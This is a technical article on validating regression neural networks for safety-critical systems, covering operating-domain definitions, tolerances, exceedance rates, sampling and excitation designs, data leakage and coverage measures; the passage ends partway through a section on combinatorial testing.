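# Validating neural networks for safety-critical regression: coverage of operating points and the limits of testing

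## Regression networks, operating points and what validation must show

A regression network is a neural network that outputs a continuous quantity, such as an engine's torque, the mass of fuel in a tank or the hours of life left in a bearing. Engineers use such networks to replace physical sensors, large tables and slow simulations. When a wrong output can lead to an accident, someone has to validate the network before it enters service, which means showing that its error stays within an agreed limit under all the conditions the system may meet. The main difficulty is that these conditions vary continuously, so there are infinitely many of them, and engineers can test only a finite number.

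### How a regression network comes about

The network is a function ŷ = f(x), where x is a list of input numbers and ŷ is the network's estimate of the true quantity y. Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

To train a network, the developer collects pairs of inputs and known correct outputs, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss function, a single number that sums up the error over all the pairs. For regression this is usually the mean squared error, MSE = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − yᵢ)², where n is the number of pairs. Once training ends and the weights stay fixed, the same input always gives the same output. Zakrzewski stresses in *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, a patent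 on aircraft fuel gauging, that training can be unpredictable but the trained network operates deterministically. How the function behaves at inputs nobody has tried remains uncertain.

Developers normally divide their data into three sets, whose roles Dalla Corte (2026), in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo, sets out for aviation. The training set determines the weights. The validation set helps the developer choose among candidate networks, for example between three layers and five. The test set stays out of both steps and gives an independent estimate of performance. The separation matters because a network with many weights can memorise its training data and still do badly on new inputs, a fault known as overfitting. A developer who looks at the test results, changes the network and tests again on the same data has lost that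 independence. (The "validation set" is an unlucky name. It serves model selection, and good results on it do not validate anything in the safety sense.)

Conventional software starts from a written specification, and an assessor can trace each piece of code back to a requirement. In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, a thesis for the certification company Lloyd's Register, Fischer (1997) observed that a network has no such rigorous specification because developers build it from data. He concluded that the assessor must examine the data set and how the developer used it.

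All this describes a static network, whose output depends only on the present input. A learned dynamic model predicts how a system evolves, and its output also depends on past inputs, past outputs or an internal state, so the same present input can produce different outputs. Recurrent networks belong to this family, and Fischer excluded them from his study because they "raise notoriously difficult problems".

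### A torque estimator as an example

In *AI Based Models as Virtual Sensors to Replace Real Sensors*, Chouhan, Bulandani and colleagues (2026) trained models of a 125 cc engine to estimate its torque and several temperatures, aiming to replace the physical sensors. They report good accuracy across the engine's operating space. To define terms, this section uses a simpler estimator of the same kind for a car, with invented numbers. Its inputs are engine speed, load (as a percentage of the maximum), coolant temperature and ambient air pressure, and its output is torque in newton metres (Nm). A safety monitor compares this estimate with the torque the driver has requested and cuts the fuel if the engine is delivering too much.

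An *operating point* is one combination of the values that describe the system's condition, such as 2,500 revolutions per minute, 60% load, coolant at 90 °C and air pressure of 98 kilopascals (kPa). The *operating domain* is the set of all operating points at which the network is meant to work. Dalla Corte writes it as a product of intervals, P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₙ. For the car, this could be 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute, 0 to 100% load, −30 to 110 °C and 60 to 105 kPa. Aviation documents use the term operational design domain (ODD), and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) treats the ODD of the learned component separately from the domain of the whole system.

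Engineers judge an output against a *reference value*, which may come from a sensor on a test bench, a simulation or a table. None of these is perfect. Zakrzewski's method for fuel gauges guarantees limits on the error only relative to the simulation of the tank, and he notes that if the simulation is inaccurate, the network will be too. Similarly, if the torque sensor on a test bench can be off by 1 Nm, a measured error of 9.5 Nm does not establish that the true error is below 10 Nm.

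The *tolerance* is the largest error that the safety analysis of the whole system allows. Dalla Corte would take it from a regulation or, if none exists, from a comparable conventional system. If there is neither, he would set it by engineering judgement in agreement with the aviation authority. One way to do so is to divide the largest deviation the system can withstand by the factor by which the system amplifies the network's error. Suppose the driver can keep control of the car with up to 20 Nm of unrequested torque, and the monitor can at most double an error in the estimate. The tolerance is then 20 / 2 = 10 Nm.

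An *exceedance* is a case in which the error is larger than the tolerance. If the bench measures 142 Nm and the network gives 145, the error is 3 Nm and all is well; an output of 155 would be an exceedance. The exceedance rate over a data set is

ExR(τ) = (number of samples with |ŷ − y| > τ) / (number of samples),

where τ is the tolerance. Dalla Corte treats this number as an estimate of the probability of failure, but only under some demanding assumptions: the samples represent real use, the reference values are accurate, the relation between inputs and output does not drift over time, and crossing τ really amounts to a failure.

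### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose two candidate networks for the car are tested on 10,000 operating points, 20 of which are starts at full load in severe cold at high altitude. Network A is off by 40 Nm at those 20 points and by 2 Nm at the rest. Network B is off by 3 Nm at every point.

| Invented test results | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (Nm²) | 7.2 | 9.0 |
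| Square root of that (Nm) | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Largest error (Nm) | 40 | 3 |
| Exceedance rate, all points | 0.2% | 0% |
| Exceedance rate, cold starts at altitude | 100% | 0% |

A developer who ranks the networks by mean squared error picks A, which fails at every cold start in the mountains. Squaring gives large errors extra weight, and the 20 cold points account for about 44% of A's total squared error, but this isn't visible in the single figure 7.2. The overall exceedance rate also looks harmless, and it depends on the *operational profile*, the probability with which each operating point occurs in real use. A car that lives in an alpine village has a very different profile from one in Lisbon. Leaving the difficult cases out of the test set also improves the score. With no cold starts, A's mean squared error would have fallen to 4.0 and its exceedance rate to zero.

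Dalla Corte proposes calculating the exceedance rate separately for different parts of the domain. He illustrates this with a hypothetical image-based network, sorting 7,284 samples by light and visibility. The rates range from 0.3% in clear daylight to 4.8% at night with visibility under one kilometre. The overall rate, weighted by sample count, is about 0.8%, one sixth of the rate in the worst group, which has only 96 samples.

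Aircraft fuel gauging is one of the oldest applications in this field. Fuel moves about in the wings as the aircraft rolls and pitches, so a network has to work out the fuel mass from indirect measurements. In *Verifying Inverse Model Neural Networks*, Sidrane, Katz and colleagues (2022) studied a gauge network that reads nine pressure sensors and three components of acceleration. They searched for its largest error by drawing 63,000 random samples for each interval of fuel mass, and also used an optimisation method that gives a proven upper limit on the error. The proven limit was much higher than the largest error found by sampling.

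To check whether this gap came from an overly pessimistic proof, Sidrane and colleagues ran the worst points from the optimisation through the original simulation and the network. The errors were almost as large as the proven limit, so random sampling had missed genuine errors. The worst error was about 15%, while most parts of the domain had maximum errors of 5 to 10%. The highest errors were in one corner of the range of roll and pitch angles. Researchers in other fields also report sampled and verified worst cases separately. For example, *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), on networks that predict settings for an electricity grid, lists the worst violations in the test set beside the worst ones verified over the full input domain.

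### How regression differs from classification

Much of the research on testing neural networks concerns classifiers, which assign a label such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist". If testers know the correct label, they can tell whether the output is right or wrong, and they can look for small input changes that change the label. A regression network has no class boundaries, and its output almost never equals the reference value exactly, so testers need a set tolerance to judge whether the output is wrong.

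That tolerance need not be the same everywhere. An extra 10 Nm is barely noticeable in a car delivering 200 Nm on a motorway. In a parking space it could push the car into a wall, and the safety analysis might allow only 4 Nm there. A tolerance set as a fixed percentage can be too strict at low torque. *Uncertainty Aware Functional Behavior Prediction and Material Fatigue Assessment for Circular Factory* (2026), for instance, reports accuracy at a tolerance of 2% relative error. For the car this would mean 4 Nm at 200 Nm, but 0.1 Nm at 5 Nm, which is probably finer than the bench can measure. So the tolerance is in general a function τ(x) of the operating point, and someone has to justify its values.

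The direction of the error can matter as much as its size. A fuel gauge that reads too high is more dangerous than one that reads too low because, as Sidrane and colleagues point out, the aircraft may have less range left than the pilot expects. A torque estimate that is too low hides surplus torque from the monitor, while one that is too high makes the monitor cut the fuel unnecessarily, which is usually less harmful, though perhaps not during overtaking. *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 study by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describes a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment for maintenance staff on the ground. An overestimate can leave a worn bearing in service, whereas an underestimate wastes a good one. In such cases, a pair of limits, −a ≤ ŷ − y ≤ b, describes the requirement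 better than a single τ.

What counts as "too large" can be subtle, as HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS show. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) presents these two open-source systems as simplified examples inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family of collision avoidance systems. HorizontalCAS recommends turns, and VerticalCAS recommends climbs and descents. Both start from a large table that scores every possible manoeuvre in every encounter on a grid of distances, angles, speeds and times. Networks learn these scores, and the system recommends the manoeuvre with the highest score. For VerticalCAS, nine small networks totalling 103 kilobytes replace a 1.22-gigabyte table and recommend the same manoeuvre as the table 94.9% of the time.

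The network performs regression on continuous scores, but the pilot receives a manoeuvre chosen from those scores. In many encounters the best two manoeuvres have nearly equal scores, so a tiny error can swap them. If the gap between them is g, an error below g/2 in every score cannot change the advice. This tolerance varies between encounters and is sometimes close to zero. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, found this problem with a table from ACAS Xu, the family's version for unmanned aircraft. A network trained on mean squared error reproduced the scores accurately but reproduced the table's turning advice only 72 to 74% of the time.

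The remedy was a loss function that treats the two directions of error differently. In the 2019 version, e is the estimated score minus the table's score, and the penalty for an error in a harmless direction is e². The penalty for overrating a manoeuvre that is not the best is c(e² + |e|), with c = 40. Underrating the best manoeuvre carries N − 1 times that penalty, where N is the number of manoeuvres. In the 2018 experiment, the asymmetric loss raised agreement on turning advice to between 90 and 94%.

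Another option is to train the network to output the best manoeuvre directly instead of the scores, which turns the task into classification. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that this generally reproduces the table better. Julian and colleagues had kept the scores because the system needs them to weigh uncertain sensor readings and to handle several intruding aircraft at once.

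### The claim that validation has to support

Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski (2002), in *Verification and validation of neural networks for safety-critical applications*, put the goal for civil aircraft in strict terms: testing must verify that no combination of inputs will generate an undesirable output. For a regression network with a symmetric tolerance this becomes a worst-case claim:

|f(x) − y(x)| ≤ τ(x) for every operating point x in the operating domain.

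A weaker claim is that the exceedance rate in real use stays below some small number p. Unlike the worst-case claim, which covers rare and common points alike, this rate claim depends on the operational profile. It can hold even if the bound is exceeded at a few points, provided the system hardly ever operates there.

A single exceedance refutes the worst-case claim, but no number of passed tests proves it without a further argument about the points in between. This limit applies even to the collision avoidance tables. Christensen and colleagues use the whole table for training, validation and testing, since they want the network to reproduce a known table and have no unseen data to account for. They can therefore check every entry, but the check covers only the grid points, and real aircraft fly at distances and angles between them.

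Engineers therefore combine several kinds of evidence, each of which bears on a different question.

| Kind of evidence | Question |
|---|---|
| Experiments on choosing training and test data | Which ways of picking data reduce large errors, and which ones reveal them? |
| Coverage of the operating domain | Which parts of the domain do the data reach, and which parts are empty? |
| Coverage criteria computed inside the network | Do testers find more exceedances when their tests activate more of the neurons? |
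| Statistical theory | After a given number of passed tests, how high could the exceedance rate still be? |
| Mathematical proof | How large can the error become between the test points? |
| Long simulations with learned dynamic models | Does the error stay small when the model builds on its own earlier predictions? |
| Project reports and certification rules | What have developers managed to show in practice, and what do authorities require? |
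| Monitoring in service | Is the network now working under conditions that the tests did not cover? |

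## Experiments on choosing training and test data

Measurements on a test bench are slow because an engine needs time to settle at every new operating point. For the car's torque estimator, ten values of each of the four inputs give 10,000 combinations, and at an assumed three minutes per point the bench would run day and night for three weeks. A fifth input with ten values would extend this to seven months. Engineers therefore choose in advance which points to measure. Chouhan and colleagues, for example, used the commercial program ETAS ASCMO to create a global design of experiments for their engine models.

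### Sampling plans for static networks

A *full grid* contains every combination of a fixed set of values for each input. It is easy to inspect, and the spacing between points is clear. But a grid with k values for each of n inputs has kⁿ points and includes only k different values of any one input. With ten values for each of four inputs, for example, it has 10,000 points. If one input is speed, ten evenly spaced values from 800 to 6,000 revolutions per minute are about 578 apart, so the whole grid can miss a narrow dip in torque at 2,250.

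A *Latin hypercube* avoids this. For N points, the engineer divides the range of each input into N equal slices and places the points so that every slice of every input contains exactly one point. A plan of 1,000 points includes 1,000 different speeds, about 5 revolutions per minute apart. A program builds the plan by shuffling the slice numbers separately for each input and combining them. An unlucky shuffle can make speed and load rise together, leaving no points at high speed and low load, so programs usually generate many plans and keep one whose points are well spread out.

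A *Sobol sequence* is a fixed list of points in which later points fall into the gaps left by earlier ones. In one dimension it runs 1/2, 3/4, 1/4 and then continues with the eighths. Its practical advantage is that the engineer can stop early or add more points later, whereas a Latin hypercube is built for one particular N. (The balance is best when the number of points is a power of two.)

In an *optimal design*, the engineer assumes a formula for the system and picks the points that determine the formula's parameters most precisely. Engineers usually measure this precision with the Fisher information matrix, whose inverse is the smallest possible covariance of the estimated parameters, and often choose the points that maximise the matrix's determinant. For a straight line, this puts half the measurements at each end of the range. This design is best if the relation really is a straight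 line but poor otherwise, because it has no measurements in the middle that could reveal a curve.

Schoukens and Ljung (2019), in *Nonlinear System Identification*, a roadmap for engineers who build models from measured data, advise against relying on such designs alone when structural model errors dominate. These errors remain however much data is used, because the chosen type of model cannot reproduce the system. Precise parameters matter little for a neural network anyway, since its weights have no physical meaning. Plans that fill the domain evenly are the more natural starting point.

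Plans that spread points evenly still need extra points at the limits of the input ranges. If severe cold, high altitude and full load each occupy the outer tenth of one input's range, the region where all three occur together is a thousandth of the domain, and an evenly spread plan of 1,000 points puts about one point there. Without points at the limits, the network has to extrapolate, which Schoukens and Ljung say engineers should avoid "at all cost" unless physical insight supports it.

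Regime changes are another reason to add points. Schoukens and Ljung describe a laboratory system in which a pump fills an upper water tank that drains into a lower one. When the lower tank overflows, its measured level stops at 10 even if the pump delivers more water. Data collected at low pumping rates don't show this limit. An engine could change in a similar way when a turbocharger starts to build pressure or a valve switches over, and the plan needs points on both sides of the change.

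Points should also be denser where the tolerance is tightest. If the error between measured points grows in proportion to the distance from the nearest one, tightening the tolerance from 10 Nm to 4 Nm (the parking case) means shrinking the spacing by a factor of 2.5. With four inputs, that takes about 39 times as many points in the same volume. This is practical only in a small part of the domain, which the safety analysis has to identify.

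### Active learning and its safe variant

All these plans are fixed before the first measurement. In *active learning*, the results so far determine the next point. The usual tool is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted value and a standard deviation for every input. The standard deviation grows with distance from the measured points. The program fits the process to the data, finds the operating point with the largest standard deviation, measures there and repeats.

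Choosing points by uncertainty alone tends to place too many near the border of the domain, where measured neighbours lie on one side only. Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, counter this with a criterion that favours measurements that give more information about a large set of random points across the domain. To reduce the computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of measurements, they train a neural network beforehand on simulated functions. During the experiment, the network proposes each new point in a single pass.

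Some operating points can damage the engine while it is being measured, and nobody knows in advance exactly where these lie. *Safe active learning* therefore fits a second model to a safety value z, defined so that z ≥ 0 is safe. In the notation of Li and colleagues, each step solves

maximise a(x) subject to P(z(x) ≥ 0) ≥ 1 − γ,

where a(x) is the expected information from measuring at x and γ is the accepted probability that the point is unsafe.

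Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024) extended this to dynamic models in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, the corrected version of a 2018 conference paper from Bosch. They modelled a high-pressure fuel injection system in which some combinations of pump actuation and engine speed raise the pressure to hazardous levels. The pressure limit was 18 megapascals. They started with 25 short input sequences around a point that an expert considered safe, then used the method to plan 250 ramps of five points each.

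Zimmer and colleagues keep the total probability of an unsafe ramp below δ over N ramps by allowing each ramp a probability of α = δ/N. For a 5% total risk over 250 ramps, α would have to be 0.0002. In their comparison on the injection system, however, α was at least 0.5, so the method could accept a ramp with an estimated 50% probability of being unsafe. This was tolerable because the system interrupts a ramp when it detects excess pressure. The safety guarantee also depends on the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates being correct after the first few safe sequences. Zimmer and colleagues acknowledge that a method requiring complete safety would never leave the area where it started.

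Zimmer and colleagues compared the method with random selection on a simulated system, under the same safety constraint. Over five repetitions, the method reduced the model error and mapped the safe region faster. *Future Aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes* (2024) returns to the rail-pressure problem with a criterion based on the expected error over the whole domain instead of the uncertainty at the next point. The error was significantly lower, and 99.2% of the measured points were safe, compared with 97.5% for the older criterion. Even at 99.2%, eight points in every thousand are unsafe, which is acceptable only if the bench has its own protection.

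The set of points that the model predicts to be safe can also become empty during an experiment. *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (2026) describes a procedure that first relaxes the safety margin. If the set is still empty, the program measures the most recent safe condition again to determine whether the model is wrong, the experiment has reached a real boundary or the sensor has failed.

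Data from active learning are useful for training but hard to use for testing. The program picks points where a Gaussian process is uncertain, so the exceedance rate over them represents neither real use nor the whole domain. A neural network trained on the same data may also be inaccurate in other regions.

### Excitation signals for dynamic models

Steady-state points, however well chosen, are not enough for a learned dynamic model. Schoukens and Ljung give a small example in which the output depends on the two previous inputs, ŷ(t) = h(u(t−1), u(t−2)). The function h is a surface above the plane of these two inputs. In a steady state the two inputs are equal, so every measurement lies on the plane's diagonal. The data contain nothing about the surface on either side of the diagonal, where the system operates whenever the driver presses or releases the pedal.

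The engineer therefore applies an *excitation signal*, an input sequence that keeps the system's state changing. One common type is a series of steps with random heights and durations. Nobody can guarantee that such a signal excites a nonlinear system sufficiently, but it has worked well in practice. *Nonlinear Model Predictive Control of A Gasoline HCCI Engine* (2015) reports using it on a real engine whose fuel ignites by compression. The steps went to an existing feedback controller as set points, and the controller computed the fuel and valve commands. All the experiments ran at 1,800 revolutions per minute, so they provide no data on other speeds.

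A *chirp*, or swept sine, is a sine wave whose frequency rises or falls steadily. In *Learning based Modelling of Throttleable Engine Dynamics for Lunar Landing Mission* (2025), engineers at the Indian Space Research Organization decided against standard sweeps for a lunar lander's engines, arguing that sweeps at a fixed amplitude produce large data sets without adding much information. They used a combined signal for all four engines and added steps and ramps at various thrust levels.

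A *multisine* contains many frequencies at once:

u(t) = Σ Uₖ cos(2πk f₀t + φₖ), with k = 1, …, F.

Here f₀ is one divided by the signal's period, Uₖ sets the strength of each frequency and φₖ is its phase, usually random. In a battery experiment that Schoukens and Ljung describe, the signal repeated every 100 seconds, which gave a frequency spacing of 0.01 Hz, and covered the band from 1 to 5 Hz. Repeating the signal helps separate noise, which differs between periods, from distortion caused by the system, which stays the same. Schoukens and Ljung recommend measuring about three periods and then repeating the experiment with new random phases, which also supplies fresh data for validation.

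| Signal | Amplitude | Frequency | States of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | Whole range, if the heights are spread evenly | Broad, depending on the step durations | Many steady levels and the transitions between them |
| Chirp | Usually one fixed amplitude | Every frequency in the band, one after another | Loops whose size depends on the frequency, with possible gaps between them |
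| Multisine with random phases | Mostly moderate values, with rare extremes | A chosen set of frequencies, all at once | Often crowded around the centre |

An input can cover the right amplitudes and frequencies without driving the system through all the relevant states. Schoukens and Ljung demonstrate this with a Duffing oscillator, a vibrating system with a nonlinear restoring force. They fitted a model to one kind of signal and validated it on two new recordings, one using the same kind of signal and the other using a sweep. The two inputs had almost the same maximum amplitude and frequency content, but the sweep drove the oscillator through a much larger range of states, and the model's errors on the sweep were much larger. Validation on the first recording alone would have missed these larger errors.

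### Two experiments on excitation signals

The roadmap also reports a direct comparison by Oliver Nelles's team at the University of Siegen. The system was the high-pressure fuel supply of a diesel engine. Its inputs were engine speed, pump actuation and injection time, and its output was again rail pressure. The engine's control unit set the injection time, because a wrong value could stop combustion or damage components. The team left out engine load because including it would have required a vehicle test bench.

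One excitation signal combined ramps and chirps. The other, OMNIPUS (OptiMized Nonlinear InPUt Signal), was a sequence of steps. The system's dominant time constant determined how long each step lasted, and a search procedure chose the step heights to distribute the operating points well within limits on amplitude and rate of change. Each signal ran for 10 minutes at 100 samples per second, giving 60,000 samples. The team trained one model on each recording, then simulated each model on new signals of both kinds.

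Schoukens and Ljung present the results as plots, in which both models mostly followed the measured pressure. The OMNIPUS model showed a minor mismatch on the ramps and chirps, while the ramp-and-chirp model showed a major one on the OMNIPUS signal, most likely because it had no informative data from that part of the domain. Both were networks of local linear models. When the team repeated the comparison with Gaussian processes, the difference almost disappeared, and the ramp-and-chirp model was only slightly worse. The choice of training signal can therefore matter a great deal, but how much depends on the type of model. The comparison covers one system and doesn't include an ordinary neural network.

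In the second experiment, Witmeur, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Space-Filling Input Design for Nonlinear System Identification*, trained a neural network by trial and error to generate the excitation signal. They divided the region of interest into a 30 × 30 grid of position and velocity. Every 0.01 seconds, the network chose the next input, within limits of ±400. It received one point for reaching a new cell, plus a bonus of 1/√H, where H is the number of visits to the current cell so far. Training took about 15 minutes on a laptop.

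They compared the resulting 20-second signal with three others under the same amplitude limit: a swept sine, a multisine optimised for low peaks, and a multisine whose phases an earlier method had optimised to fill the space. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the frequency band of these signals first. The results for a mass on a nonlinear spring were:

| Signal | Share of region covered | Largest gap (share of covered area) | Unevenness of spread |
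|---|---|---|---|
| Low-peak multisine | 18.79% | 0.071% | 1.09 |
| Swept sine | 44.97% | 0.067% | 1.44 |
| Space-filling multisine | 47.34% | 0.092% | 1.99 |
| Learned signal | 71.72% | 0.184% | 0.52 |

The learned signal was an oscillation near the system's resonance at about 2 Hz, with slowly varying amplitude. Engineers already knew that this kind of signal was effective, but the program had no prior information about it. The learned signal also left the largest single gap of the four, at the centre of the region, because the trajectory started there and never came back. In a real system this could be a bad place for a gap, since the centre is the position of rest.

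On the second test system, a Van der Pol oscillator, the learned signal had a smaller advantage. It covered 30.46% of the region, less than either multisine (36.93% and 35.75%), but it spread its samples more evenly and left the smallest gap.

Witmeur and colleagues expect better coverage to reduce errors, but they have not yet trained any models on these data to test this. They designed the signals using the exact equations of the two systems. In practice, an engineer would first need a rough model, and its inaccuracies would affect the design. Both systems have only two states, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of states.

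### Keeping the test data separate

A good plan can still lead to a misleading test if the test data are chosen in the most convenient way, which is to pool all the measurements and draw 20% at random. If a test bench records 100 samples per second, nearly every test sample then has a neighbour in the training set taken within a hundredth of a second of it, and the network only has to memorise that neighbour to predict the test sample well. This is a form of *leakage*, which *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) defines as information reaching the model's development that would not be available when it makes a real prediction.

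Dynamic models often use windows of L consecutive samples, each starting s samples after the previous one. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) gives the proportion of samples that neighbouring windows share as (L − s)/L. For L = 700 and s = 1, this is 99.86%, so a random split puts near-copies of most test windows into the training set.

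Le and Nguyen (2026), in *Charging Phase Health Indicators for Battery State-of-Health Estimation*, measured how much a random split can understate a regression model's error. They estimated the remaining capacity of four lithium-ion batteries, as a percentage of original capacity, over 623 discharge cycles. In one test, they assigned cycles to five groups at random and held out each group in turn. In the other, they trained on three batteries and tested on the fourth. The root mean square error, averaged over four types of model, was 2.22% with random groups and 4.86% with whole batteries held out.

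The consequences for safety can be larger than this factor suggests. If the tolerance were 5% and the errors followed a normal distribution around zero, about 2.4% of errors would exceed the tolerance under the random split, compared with about 30% on a new battery. This evidence is limited because Le and Nguyen used tree-based models instead of neural networks and had only four batteries. One model's error ranged from 3.3% to 6.4% depending on which battery they held out. When they trained on early cycles and tested on later ones, preliminary results were worse than predicting the average.

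*Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026) reports an even wider gap. A model explained 82% of the variation in turnaround time when the rows were split at random, but only 20% when whole port calls were held out. A simple lookup by port, berth and date explained 99.5%, so the model could score well while learning little about ships.

Leakage affects neural networks too. *Protocol before progress* (2026) reports tests of TrAISformer, a network that predicts the paths of ships. Its average error one hour ahead was 2.23 km for vessels it had never seen and 1.64 km with a random split. With unseen vessels, the validation error reached its minimum after 13 passes through the data and then rose, a sign of overfitting. With the random split, it kept falling until pass 28, so a developer would have trained for too long without any warning.

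Random splits are not always wrong. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026), a survey of 2,047 data sets, concludes that they are adequate for typical benchmark data without a time structure. Separately settled points from a Latin hypercube, measured in random order on one engine, may come close to this. But such a test still shows only how the network performs on that engine. What to hold out depends on the claim:

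| Claim about the network | What to hold out |
|---|---|
| It works on new journeys with the same engine | Whole journeys or bench runs |
| It works on other engines of the same type | Whole engines |
| It keeps working as the engine ages | The latest days or months |
| It works at speeds between the measured ones | All data at selected speeds |

*Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) follows the last row. Its data contain 217 measurements at 21 engine speeds, and each of seven splits reserves all the measurements at three speeds for testing. *Credible CO2 Comparisons* (2026) holds out whole journeys and lists the error for each one, so readers can see how much journeys differ.

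Leakage can also enter through data preparation. Even the averages used to scale the inputs should be calculated from the training data alone. In the ship-path tests, a map of common routes built from all the data would have included the routes of the test vessels, even though those vessels were kept out of the training set.

### Operational profile or even spread

Testers must also decide where in the domain the separate test data should lie. If the data follow the operational profile, their exceedance rate directly estimates the rate in service, but rare conditions hardly appear. For example, if cold starts at altitude make up 0.2% of use, a test of 1,000 points contains about two of them.

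Spreading the points evenly gives these conditions more weight, but the raw exceedance rate then no longer describes real use. Engineers can correct for this by dividing the domain into groups and weighting each group's rate by how often it occurs:

rate in use = Σ (share of use in group) × (exceedance rate in group).

Suppose cold starts make up 0.2% of use, and 500 tests at cold starts produce 5 exceedances while 500 tests elsewhere produce none. The raw exceedance rate is 0.5%, but weighting each group by its share of use gives 0.002 × 1% = 0.002%. The weighted estimate assumes that the profile is known and that the tests represent each group fairly. Splitting the tests evenly also leaves only 500 for the conditions that make up 99.8% of use, where a profile-based test would have had 998. Spreading tests evenly across conditions can also waste measurements on combinations that never occur.

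An average over normal use can also hide poor results for individual units. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (2026) examines a method that gives each estimate of battery health an interval meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Across all the test batteries, the intervals contained the true value 90.6% of the time, but for 28% of the batteries they did so less than 85% of the time. When the data were split differently, the intervals for the worst battery contained the true value in only 1.4% of its 148 test cycles.

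For a safety-critical network, it makes sense to keep two test sets and report their results separately. One follows the operational profile and supports the claim about the exceedance rate in use. The other covers the whole domain, with extra points at the limits, at regime changes and where the tolerance is tight, and is used to search for counterexamples to the worst-case claim. Choosing training data involves a similar compromise. Schoukens and Ljung advise using excitation signals that resemble later use, because an imperfect model will then have its smallest errors where it operates most. This helps reduce the average error, but rare conditions still need enough training data of their own.

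## Measuring how much of the operating domain the data cover

Engineers can measure how much of the operating domain a test set covers in several ways. All of these measures use only the inputs of the data points, so engineers can calculate them before training a network, and the results do not depend on the network's accuracy.

### Ranges, hulls, balls and densities

The simplest check compares the measured range of each input with its full range:

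Rᵢ = (largest measured xᵢ − smallest measured xᵢ) / (bᵢ − aᵢ),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the limits of input i in the operating domain. A value below 100% means that the network may have to extrapolate, so the check is worth doing, but it is very easy to pass. For the car's torque estimator, two measurements are enough: one with speed, load, temperature and pressure all at their lowest values, and one with all four at their highest.

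The *convex hull* of a data set contains every weighted average of its points, Σ λᵢxᵢ with λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ λᵢ = 1. With two inputs, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Coverage is the volume of the hull divided by the volume of the domain. The two measurements above would give zero coverage, because their hull is only a line. But 16 measurements at the corners of the domain would give 100% coverage with none in the interior. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) lists this failure to detect gaps among the hull's known weaknesses, along with its poor scaling.

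Another approach looks at the neighbourhood of each point. Asudeh, Shahbazi and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Insufficient Data Coverage for Ordinal Continuous-Valued Attributes*, first rescale every input to run from 0 to 1. A point q then counts as covered if at least k data points lie within a distance ρ of it:

|{t ∈ D : Δ(t, q) ≤ ρ}| ≥ k,

where D is the data set and Δ is the distance. For k = 1, the covered region is the union of balls with radius ρ around the data points. With two inputs, a program can map this region exactly. The exact method becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, so Asudeh and colleagues check a random sample of points instead.

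The result depends heavily on the radius. A four-dimensional ball has a volume of π²ρ⁴/2, so doubling the radius multiplies the volume by 16. If we ignore the edges of the domain, 1,000 random samples of the torque estimator's inputs cover about 39% of it with ρ = 0.1 and almost all of it with ρ = 0.2. Asudeh and colleagues leave the choice of ρ and k mainly to people who know the application. Rescaling is also a choice, and it makes 520 revolutions per minute, 10 percentage points of load, 14 °C and 4.5 kPa count as equal distances, although they may affect the torque very differently.

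*Kernel density estimation* replaces the hard edge of the ball with a smooth bump around each sample:

p(x) = (1 / (N hⁿ)) Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

Here N is the number of samples, n is the number of inputs, K is the shape of the bump (often a normal curve) and h is its width. The engineer treats regions with p(x) below some threshold as gaps. A large h can smooth over a narrow gap, and the threshold is hard to justify. The density always adds up to one over the whole space, so if the engineer adds 9,000 motorway samples to an existing 1,000, the density in the mountains falls to about a tenth, even though the mountain data have not changed.

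### Counting occupied cells

Engineers can avoid these distances by dividing each input's range into bins. Every combination of bins is a cell, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one data point:

coverage = (number of occupied cells) / (number of cells).

With ten bins for each of its four inputs, the torque estimator's domain has 10⁴ = 10,000 cells. If the engineer draws N points uniformly at random over the domain, a given cell stays empty with probability (1 − 1/10,000)ᴺ. For N = 10,000 this is about 37%, so the points fill only about 63% of the cells, and some of those cells receive three or four points.

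The last empty cells take the longest to fill. When j cells are still empty, the next point lands in one of them with probability j/10,000, which takes 10,000/j attempts on average. Adding these up for every j from 10,000 down to 1 gives

10,000 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 98,000 points.

At three minutes per point, covering every cell by random sampling would take nearly seven months on the test bench, compared with three weeks if one point were deliberately placed in each cell.

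Bins also create artificial borders. Asudeh and colleagues give the example of a data set that labels people "young" up to age 35 and "old" from 36. For the torque estimator, speeds of 1,319 and 1,321 revolutions per minute fall into different bins, while 1,321 and 1,839 share one.

### Covering pairs and triples of values

Even 10,000 measurements may be too many. *Combinatorial testing* requires only that the data include every combination of bins for every pair of inputs, or every set of three. The torque estimator has six pairs of inputs with 100 combinations each, so the data would need to cover 600 pair combinations.

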